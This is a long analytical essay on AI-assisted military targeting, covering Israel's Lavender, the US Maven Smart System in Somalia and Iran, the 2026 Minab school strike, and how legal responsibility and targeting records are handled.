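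Legal scholars have since drawn conclusions from these reports. Dorsey and Bo's 2025 law journal case study relies on the reported use of the systems, so it cannot independently confirm what happened. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, discusses an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. If the military's description is accurate, much of that argument would be weaker, because Lavender would only be helping analysts find files.

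In November 2024, a Google employee requested access to the company's Gemini AI for the Israeli military, according to internal documents obtained by The Washington Post and cited by Common Dreams. The military wanted to build an assistant for processing documents and audio. The request does not show that Google's products were used to run Gospel or Lavender, or to select anyone for attack.

South Africa has accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the case raises the question of whether software made crucial decisions about what to bomb.

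Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. Separate target files and the proportionality rule do encourage people to judge each strike in isolation. But one high command order, issued on 8 October 2023, set a limit across all strikes in Gaza, which together could endanger up to 500 civilians a day. The high command removed the limit two days later, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

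## The US Maven system in Somalia and Iran

American officials have promoted their targeting software at conferences and in public demonstrations, but they rarely disclose which strikes it influenced. The software began as Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to search drone footage. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had been recording more video than analysts could watch. The first Maven programs looked for people and vehicles in the footage.

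Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over and built the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines image recognition with other intelligence and strike-planning tools. "Maven" can mean either the image-recognition models or the platform. Claims about its accuracy are usually about the models, while claims about its speed are usually about the platform.

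The platform has spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a May 2024 contract extended it to thousands of users at five major commands. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the platform a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget.

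### What an operator sees and does

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) describes the system in detail in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The operator works from a map that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. When a model detects a possible target in a video feed, a yellow box appears around it, and the operator can confirm or correct the label.

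The operator can then select the target, and the platform proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it. The operator can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, and can order the strike and watch the result from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

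Time, distance and fuel do not measure civilian harm. The platform also shows operators information about civilian populations, which they can take into account, but CSIS does not say whether this information affects the ranking.

Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. At that ratio, a target file that took ten hours would include 18 minutes of analysis. If software did all the gathering, an analyst could spend the ten hours analysing one file, or complete 33 files with 18 minutes of analysis each.

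### What language models add

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified military networks. Claude then supplied the platform's language functions, which let users ask questions in plain English, upload documents for analysis and build assistants for routine tasks without writing code. A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also find patterns across thousands of image detections and help analysts develop courses of action. An unnamed official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

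Accounts differ on whether Claude helped to choose targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that coordinates other programs and does not directly recommend targets. Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than any language model. But Air Force Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, a summary of Washington Post reporting, also says the combined platform ranked targets in real time.

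Both descriptions could be true. If an officer asks for the ten most important radar sites and another program supplies the scores, the language model has not recommended a target, but it has had to interpret "important". Using the model to draft legal justifications is more worrying, because a lawyer who starts from a fluent argument for a strike may find it harder to notice what the argument leaves out.

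The Pentagon has since removed Claude because of a contract dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that Maven had changed models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both of them". Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

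Users' preferences and a model's speed don't reliably show whether its advice has changed. Models gave differing advice in the nuclear crisis tests, so a new model could interpret an officer's request differently even if the screen looked the same. The ICRC wants developers to retest a system after this kind of change.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known evidence of Maven's efficiency comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In 2020, the corps began exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which software searched wide areas for possible targets and soldiers passed them digitally to a unit that could fire (MeriTalk, 2024). *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

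The comparison does not isolate the effect of AI, because communications, sensors and databases also improved in those two decades. It is also between an exercise and a war, where the enemy hides and civilians act unpredictably. Even if the smaller team matched the older cell's output, it may have made more mistakes.

Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the corps' goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people split those decisions equally and worked alone, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be plenty of time to dismiss an empty field, but it is very little for approving an attack on a house. An hourly total that counts both as decisions is therefore a poor measure of the quality of review.

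### How often the image recognition is right

According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These appear to be the latest public figures. CSIS says the platform has improved dramatically since the 2023–2024 exercises but gives no accuracy rate.

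The "60 per cent" figure could mean that the software misses 40 of every 100 military vehicles, which would let targets escape. It could also mean that 40 of every 100 objects the software labels as military vehicles are something else, which may put a civilian lorry on a target list.

Suppose the figure has the second meaning, and the software labels 1,000 objects as military vehicles, 600 of them correctly. If analysts judge each label correctly 84 per cent of the time, they will approve 504 correct labels and 64 wrong ones, so about 11 per cent of the approved labels will be wrong. If only 300 of the labels are correct, as might happen in bad weather, about 31 per cent of the approved labels will be wrong. This assumes that neither the weather nor the software's labels affect the analysts' accuracy, so the true share could well be higher.

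A correct label can also lead to a disputed strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 American raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm worker in the vehicle, lost an arm, and two of his friends died. He says they were on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

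Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The dispute is over who was in it and whether it was a threat, which a higher detection rate would not have resolved.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before and after that date. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The first three rows of the table come from a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row follows from them.

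| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

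The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. The reported fractions imply that about nine of 64 strikes harmed civilians in the first period and at least 31 of 153 did in the second. If the true risk had been the same in both periods, a gap of that size would still appear about one time in four.

Airwars' minimum counts also seem to include weakly supported allegations. They total 104 civilian deaths across the two periods, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page covering nearly 19 years from 2007, gives a range of only 91 to 167 deaths for incidents with at least "fair" evidence. Its range for all local allegations is 244 to 407. If weak allegations were more common in the second period, part of the apparent rise would reflect differences in reporting.

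### Changed rules and more strikes

Changes other than Maven could explain the increase. In 2017, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed these rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more.

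The timing suggests that these decisions initially mattered more than Maven. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes between the designation and the end of 2017, or nearly four a month. The War Horse reports that US Africa Command had declared 33 airstrikes from 2012 to the end of the Obama administration. Amnesty counted 47 strikes in 2018, about four a month, so the pace barely changed in Maven's first year. It then jumped to 12 a month in the first two months of 2019. Maven may have contributed to that rise if the military took a year to make good use of it.

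The new rules were also in force during the last part of Shabibi's "before" period. In November 2017, before Maven arrived, a strike killed three men who had gone to irrigate farmland and were sleeping under a tree. The Intercept (2019) reports that Amnesty linked their deaths to the broader authority to strike.

Shabibi acknowledges these other factors. The number of strikes Maven assisted is classified, so the 153 strikes in the second period may include many in which it played no part. Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate is fair, but the data do not show that Maven increased harm either. It might have prevented some deaths that looser rules would otherwise have caused. Testing this would require comparing strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, which only the military could do.

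Manson's reporting gives reasons to doubt that the military introduced the software cautiously. The earliest models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Those rates may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from there. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

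The article includes no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir responded that Maven's technology was critical to deterring war and protecting civilians, but did not address the Somalia figures. US forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, according to the archived Airwars page. A similar study of the present campaign would be harder because in 2025 Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) takes its total from the command's own count.

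### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

One death in Iraq seemed at first to be more clearly linked to Maven. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. A strike on a parked car killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. That month, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven had helped identify the targets, and told Bloomberg, "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats."

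The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian death in the strikes and sent al-Rawi's family a condolence letter. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, asked whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

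If the command cannot tell which strikes used AI, finding no sign of it in one investigation is weak evidence that AI was not used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says that none examined the technology used to choose the target. Al-Rawi is a confirmed civilian death in a set of strikes that Maven reportedly supported, but nobody has shown that Maven selected the car.

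In 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If that notice stayed in a target's file and was copied into the strike record, investigators could at least tell which strikes to examine.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale after it began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air defence sites. That is an average of about 340 a day, compared with 430 a day in the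 first 35 days of Israel's campaign in Gaza.

Stanley said the campaign "leveraged" Maven to strike all 13,000 targets, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. For some of them, Maven may only have displayed existing intelligence or helped match an aircraft to a target that analysts had chosen long before, so AI did not necessarily propose them all. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

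Classified use of the platform rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next. At the peak, its language models processed about 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. Divided among the 80,000 users CSIS estimates, that would be 250,000 tokens each, about what Breaking Defense says a heavy user gets through in a day. The token figures do not show how much of the text people read or how much of the use was for targeting, because automated assistants can use large numbers of tokens without anyone reading them, and summarising a supply report also uses tokens.

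Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said AI could help staff process information in seconds when it used to take hours and sometimes days, according to RTÉ. The Pentagon has not shown how much of the time saved went into checking targets.

Officials say people still make the decisions. Defense One reports that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. Stanley said a human will always analyse the situation and apply "operational art, context, and legal intent". Critics quoted by Klare worry that approval could become a formality as the time for each decision shrinks. Neither side gives the figures needed to settle the matter: the number of reviewers, the time they spent on each target and the share of nominations they rejected.

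The pace of strikes only roughly indicates the pace of review, because intelligence staff build databases of possible targets before a war and could have examined many of the first day's 1,000 sites months earlier. At the average of 340 a day, the ten reviewers in the earlier example would have about 42 minutes for each target instead of 14. Reviewers were probably under the most strain when targets were new or moving, but the Pentagon has not published how many of these there were.

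Stanley argues that people and machines can reduce errors by checking each other. That should work when software mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher and an analyst can look at the image. Many targets in Iran, however, were fixed installations, which are easier to recognise than the camouflaged vehicles that defeat image recognition in Ukraine. For a fixed site, the more dangerous mistake may be an outdated entry in the target database, as in the strike on the school in Minab on the first day. If the analyst and the software both rely on that entry, comparing their conclusions will not reveal the error.

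## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli bombing of Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in the south of the country. The strike came during lessons and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still classed it as part of that base.

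Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* reconstructs how that classification led to the strike. It relies largely on press reports about a preliminary military inquiry, so the official findings may correct parts of it.

Counts of the dead differ by about 20. Independent UN human rights experts gave a toll of at least 175 in a UN debate. Iran's foreign ministry spoke of 168 "little angels", according to Middle East Eye. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, gave the same number for pupils, teachers, staff and relatives combined, according to Arab News' *UN demands ‘justice’ after Iran school strike*. Amnesty International gives 168 in one version of its findings and 156 in another. Airwars (2026), in an assessment updated in October, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted at least 156 dead, according to YAC News' *UN investigators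 conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026).

These last two counts are among the most recent and the lowest, which suggests that some early figures were too high, though both are minimums. Outsiders have had trouble checking any of the counts. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) says that the agency could not reach the site and that foreign media need explicit approval from the Iranian authorities to report.

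### A school in the target database

The building was separated from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security. A fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school also had a colourful website and had been online for years (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*). Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

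A reviewer could have discovered the change without relying on the target database. Human Rights Watch (2026) published a satellite image taken nine days before the attack and used older images to show when the compound had split into sections. The recent image alone might not have been enough, since bases also contain fences and sports fields. Comparing it with an image from before 2013 would have shown that this part of the site had changed, and a web search would have shown that it had become a school.

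The DIA did not update its entry. In 2019, an analyst reportedly made a note about the site in a tool that was not linked to the target database, so an officer who opened the target's file would probably not have seen it. Officials also reportedly disregarded warnings to recheck old entries. Anyone can check the building's history against satellite images, but confirming these two reports would require internal files. They are consistent with a June Bloomberg report that attributed the strike to several intelligence errors and poor coordination between agencies, as summarised in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026).

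Expiry dates on database entries might have caught the error without anyone suspecting this particular building. The database could, for instance, have blocked an entry from reaching strike planners if nobody had checked it against new imagery in the past year. Linking the analyst's tool to the database would also have helped, but only if the note was clear enough for a stranger to act on.

Old entries are a known danger. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map. The number of such errors depends on how often buildings change use and how long entries go unchecked. If two in every 1,000 military buildings became civilian each year, about 20 in every 1,000 entries would be wrong after ten years without a check. An annual check would keep the number at about two or fewer.

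Such a check need not take long. If comparing old and new images takes 15 minutes per site, 1,000 sites take 250 hours, which ten analysts could finish in a little over three working days. These figures are illustrative, and some sites would need much longer, but a force planning a campaign against fixed targets can usually find that much time.

### Coordinates, approval and missile

Officers at US Central Command reportedly created coordinates for the strike from the DIA's data without checking that data against current images or intelligence. According to Just Security, American doctrine requires target data to be current and directs targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources. The officer who created the coordinates therefore had a reason and an opportunity to ask when someone had last confirmed the building's use.

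Optional vetting by intelligence agencies may not have helped, because commanders are supposed to use it only for doubtful targets, and a building listed as part of a naval base would not have seemed doubtful. A target with the wrong label can therefore miss the check most likely to correct the error. One way to address this would be to vet a random sample of targets that seem straightforward.

Military lawyers also review targets, but a lawyer who reads that a building belongs to an active base has little reason to object. It would have been useful to ask what evidence there was of the building's present use and how old that evidence was. The military label would also have distorted any estimate of civilian harm, because an analyst who believed the building was military would not have expected a few hundred children inside. Just Security puts the number of pupils present at 170 to 264.

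Former military leaders told Albergotti that people would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they would usually send the target for analysis by software that compares satellite images for small changes. Nobody has established publicly whether anyone requested this analysis for the Minab site.

Under this arrangement, software that could find a change people had overlooked runs only after a person has noticed something odd. Running the software on every fixed target first, then giving reviewers the sites that had changed, would make better use of both. If ten reviewers were always on duty for the first day's 1,000 or so targets, they would have roughly 14 to 29 minutes for each target in a window of 24 to 48 hours. That could be enough to compare two images, but the Pentagon has not published how many reviewers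 there were.

The missile appears to have hit where its operators aimed it, so a more accurate weapon would not have helped. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, examined satellite images of the site and told reporters that all the buildings, including the school, had taken "picture perfect" hits. TribLive reports that he considered "target misidentification" the most likely explanation.

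NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* (2026) found that strikes had also hit a health clinic near the school, which suggests that the problem may have gone beyond one building. If planners used an outline of the base from before it was divided, every building inside that outline could still have been labeled as military. That would explain both hits, but no official finding has confirmed it.

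A pause after the first impact might have limited the deaths. Just Security describes three impacts in quick succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. Airwars counts at least two missiles that hit the school and a pharmacy next door, and Iranian officials also describe two. A check of the site between missiles might have revealed children or arriving parents, but it would have required a sensor overhead, a person watching and enough time to stop the next missile. The public evidence does not show whether any of these existed.

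### Whether AI played a part

Critics quickly suspected AI, partly because of the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic. In March, Albergotti reported on the news site Semafor that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed human analysts instead. They said the analysts had either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. According to these sources, the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target from a list that Central Command had compiled over decades, while the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

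Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can search far more material than people can. That is plausible for a program that compares old and new images or searches the web for a building's name. But a language model that summarised the DIA's entry would probably have repeated its error. The sources were also describing how the process normally works, which is weaker evidence than this target's file would be.

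Investigators were reportedly examining whether software for analysing maps and imagery had carried the old classification forward or failed to flag it, although officials thought this unlikely. Just Security suggests that if the Maven Smart System had imported the DIA's label without a check, it could have given the existing error "a false aura of analytical confidence". An operator who sees an old label on a recent satellite image may assume that the label is recent too. Displaying the label's date beside it would help operators avoid this mistake.

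The argument about speed and scale applies even if AI did not select the school. Albergotti also reports the worry that reviewers will not keep up with the software, and Jack Shanahan, a former head of Project Maven, warned of "short-circuiting critical human review". A force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day may also work much further down its list than one that can strike 100, and reach entries that nobody has examined recently.

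The strongest evidence against speed as the main cause is that the error went uncorrected for about a decade, including years when analysts were not under wartime pressure. But speed could still have weakened the final review. A log showing that someone spent 20 minutes comparing images of the compound and still approved the target would suggest poor training or poor images. If the log showed ten seconds, workload would be a better explanation.

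Investigators would also need to know whether Maven displayed or ranked the target, whether any program had compared images of the site, and whether the reviewer could see the date of the DIA's entry. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March to ask how much the military had used AI in the Iran strikes. Until the Pentagon publishes these details, the evidence supports bad data and missed checks as causes but does not show whether software made them worse.

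### The inquiries

A US official told AP (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that by 5 March an initial internal inquiry had found that American forces were probably responsible. President Donald Trump had blamed Iran and suggested on 9 March that it might have Tomahawk missiles, but no American official offered evidence for this. Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to use them. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that Israel was not aware of any strikes of its own in the area.

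Two American officials confirmed the preliminary finding to The Intercept on 11 March (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). The Pentagon opened a formal investigation, which was to include interviews with those who planned, commanded and carried out the strike. Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that Hegseth had drastically reduced a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. The office could have supplied reviewers who did not depend on the target list, though nobody has shown that it would have examined this site.

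If stale data had put a school on the target list, as the preliminary finding suggested, other entries of the same age could contain the same kind of error. Checking them was urgent because, at the campaign's average pace, US forces would attack several thousand more targets. Central Command could have suspended strikes on old entries until someone had compared them with recent images, but it remains unclear whether it did.

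CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had delayed a further assessment by the DIA after two initial phases. One source said it would not have settled who was at fault but could have served as evidence. A US official said the Pentagon's investigation was meant to replace the assessment and that the two could not run at the same time. There is a good case for having outsiders investigate, because the DIA would otherwise be judging its own database, but a technical search for more outdated entries need not wait for a decision about blame.

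The independent investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, according to CNN. The official said the later delay was due to further examination, which was needed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave Congress another reason on 19 May. He said the investigation was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile site, according to Iran International's *CENTCOM chief says Iran school was on active missile site* (2026).

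In July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the administration to disclose the findings within a week. Press accounts in September described a string of preventable failures, but the report remained unpublished. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to release it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's account. The elections have passed, but it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has published the report.

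### Precautions and criminal responsibility

The duty to take all feasible precautions, including verifying the target, is the most relevant to the known facts. Just Security argues that relying on data many years out of date is hard to reconcile with this duty, because the site was fixed and its civilian use was visible in unclassified images. Amnesty International also concluded that the strike pointed to a failure to take feasible precautions.

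The United States accepts an attacker's reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful, so a mistake alone would not establish a breach under its reading of the law. A defender of the planners could argue that their belief was reasonable because Central Command was preparing thousands of targets and had to trust the agency responsible for the data. Reasonableness is harder to show the older the entry was and the easier it was to check. Under the law, whether an object is a military objective also depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack, so the building's use in 2012 cannot establish that it was one.

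Other protections depended on somebody recognising the school. Attackers must presume that an object that normally has a civilian use is civilian if there is doubt, but a reviewer who saw only a military label would have had no doubt. Similarly, an officer judging proportionality who expected an empty military building would have expected little civilian harm. Verification has to come first because these judgements could have been soundly reasoned and still led to disaster.

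Cooper's description of the site changes little. Active missile launchers next door may be lawful targets, but their presence does not make the school one. It does make the school's existence more important to the planners, who would have had to include the children in their estimate of civilian harm even if they had aimed only at the launchers.

The UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, according to *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News report reprinted by Global Issues. These attacks included the strike on the school, which the mission called clearly identifiable, and another that killed 22 civilians in the city of Lamerd. An attack with a precise missile can still be indiscriminate, because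 the term covers attacks not directed at a specific military objective.

Just Security had argued that the facts known at the time fell well short of a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, criminalises intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects, and nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known the building was a school. But the mission found that American forces had acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The two disagree partly about which state of mind the crime requires and partly about what the people involved knew.

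The reported warnings about old entries could therefore matter a great deal. An officer who never considered that the data might be out of date may have been negligent. One who had read a warning, understood that some entries were probably wrong and used them without checking took a known risk, which is much closer to recklessness. Investigators would have to establish who received the warnings and whether they had the authority to hold back a target.

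The mission's finding uses the "reasonable grounds" standard, which is lower than the one a criminal court applies, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission's report goes to the UN Human Rights Council for discussion.

Just Security considers dereliction of duty, an offence under Article 92 of American military law, a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone had a duty to verify the target, knew or should have known about that duty, and negligently failed to carry it out, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. That person would be hard to identify because one office kept the entry, another turned it into coordinates and a third approved the strike. Article 92 also applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian analyst who had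 left the entry unchanged.

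## How responsibility is recorded, investigated and enforced

The Minab inquiries have to divide responsibility for one mistake among several offices. When software has shaped a decision, those who built it, those who set its thresholds and those who chose to use it may share the blame, each under a different legal test.

### Who can answer, and under what test

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders. A claimant has to show that the conduct was the state's and that it breached an obligation, such as the duty to take feasible precautions. The claimant usually doesn't have to name the person at fault or prove that anyone meant to break the law, so this test suits cases in which many people each made a small mistake. But few courts can hear such a claim, and proving what was feasible is hard because the attacker holds the files.

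The officer who approves an attack is responsible for that decision. Under the Rome Statute, which the United States has not joined, a prosecutor generally has to prove that the officer intentionally directed the attack at civilians or knew that it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. An officer who sincerely believed an AI system's wrong label for a target did neither. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient in a case about attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. By that standard, an officer who knew that a system's labels were often wrong and used them unchecked would be more likely to be convicted. But the system's average error rate is weak evidence of what the officer knew about a particular building.

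A military commander can also be held criminally responsible for crimes by subordinates, under a doctrine called command responsibility. The Rome Statute requires proof that the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or have it investigated. A wrong recommendation from software does not meet this test by itself, because software is not a subordinate and the recommendation is not a crime. If the approving officer made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for which the commander can be held responsible.

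Developers are the least exposed to legal liability. The Rome Statute punishes people who assist a war crime only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it. Other international courts have found it enough that a person contributed substantially to the crime and knew their work would help. An engineer who tuned a threshold a year before a war will rarely meet either test. Victims could sue the supplier instead, but American courts give military contractors a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product matched them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

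### Whether responsibility disappears

Khyati Singh, a defence researcher in New Delhi, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) that responsibility can vanish between the people involved. In Singh's example, a system mistakes a hospital for a command centre and recommends an attack. The commander has little time and sees a score near 100 per cent. The analyst cannot see the data behind the score, and the programmer wrote the code months or years earlier without knowing where it would be used. Singh says the law then places the whole burden on the last person to approve the attack, who had no realistic way to contest the recommendation.

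In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official gave the usual answer that the person using an AI tool and that person's superiors, not the software, are responsible for using it lawfully. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) agrees that state, command and individual responsibility all still apply, but warns that flawed data, operator error and poor oversight may combine to make it much harder to establish who was responsible.

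The official is right that someone always has a legal duty, but commanders can't always be convicted under command responsibility, because that doctrine requires an underlying crime. A better reply to Singh is that commanders also answer for their own choices. A commander who tells staff to treat a program's output as an order, or sets a pace that leaves 20 seconds per file, has made a decision that investigators can examine without tracing every later mistake. It may still be impossible to prove criminal guilt for a particular death, but that can also happen without AI, such as when people make an honest mistake using an old paper map.

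Responsibility is harder to assign when an attack changes after approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm after a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter, and the swarm hunts them one by one. If the swarm attacks unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. Decision support can cause a milder version of this problem if the software proposes a different weapon after an officer has approved a strike.

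Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. A bill by Senator Adam Schiff would require a designated commander for each engagement "or class of engagements", so one designation could cover hundreds of strikes. Naming someone does little more than decide in advance whom to punish unless that person meets the conditions for meaningful review described earlier, which Singh reduces to comprehension, time and the freedom to dismiss a recommendation.

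### What a usable record would hold

Investigators need to reconstruct what the reviewer saw at the time, which may differ from what the database contains now. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, but Just Security finds that the Senate proposals give little guidance on what those records should contain. A usable record would need at least the following:

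| Entry | What to save | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | Source and date of each decisive fact | Was the military label ten years old? |
| System output | The screen as displayed, with the model version, settings and score | Did the software rank the target or only display it? |
| Alternatives | Other options shown, and any that a filter removed | Was a smaller weapon or a delay available? |
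| Time spent | When each reviewer opened the file, asked for more information and decided | Could anyone have compared two images? |
| Reasons | Each reviewer's own words for accepting or refusing, and any ruling by a superior | Did someone object, and who overruled them? |

Saving the output itself is important because a language model may answer differently the next time, and investigators may not be able to rerun the old model. Maven changed language models in 2026, so investigators could not test a decision from March on the system Maven's users have now.

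Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want developers to preserve the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This could reveal a misunderstood request, but a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced the answer, so the file should also include the source data. Reviewers' written reasons have a similar weakness, since busy people reuse stock phrases. If an investigator finds the same sentence in many files, the reviews may have been cursory.

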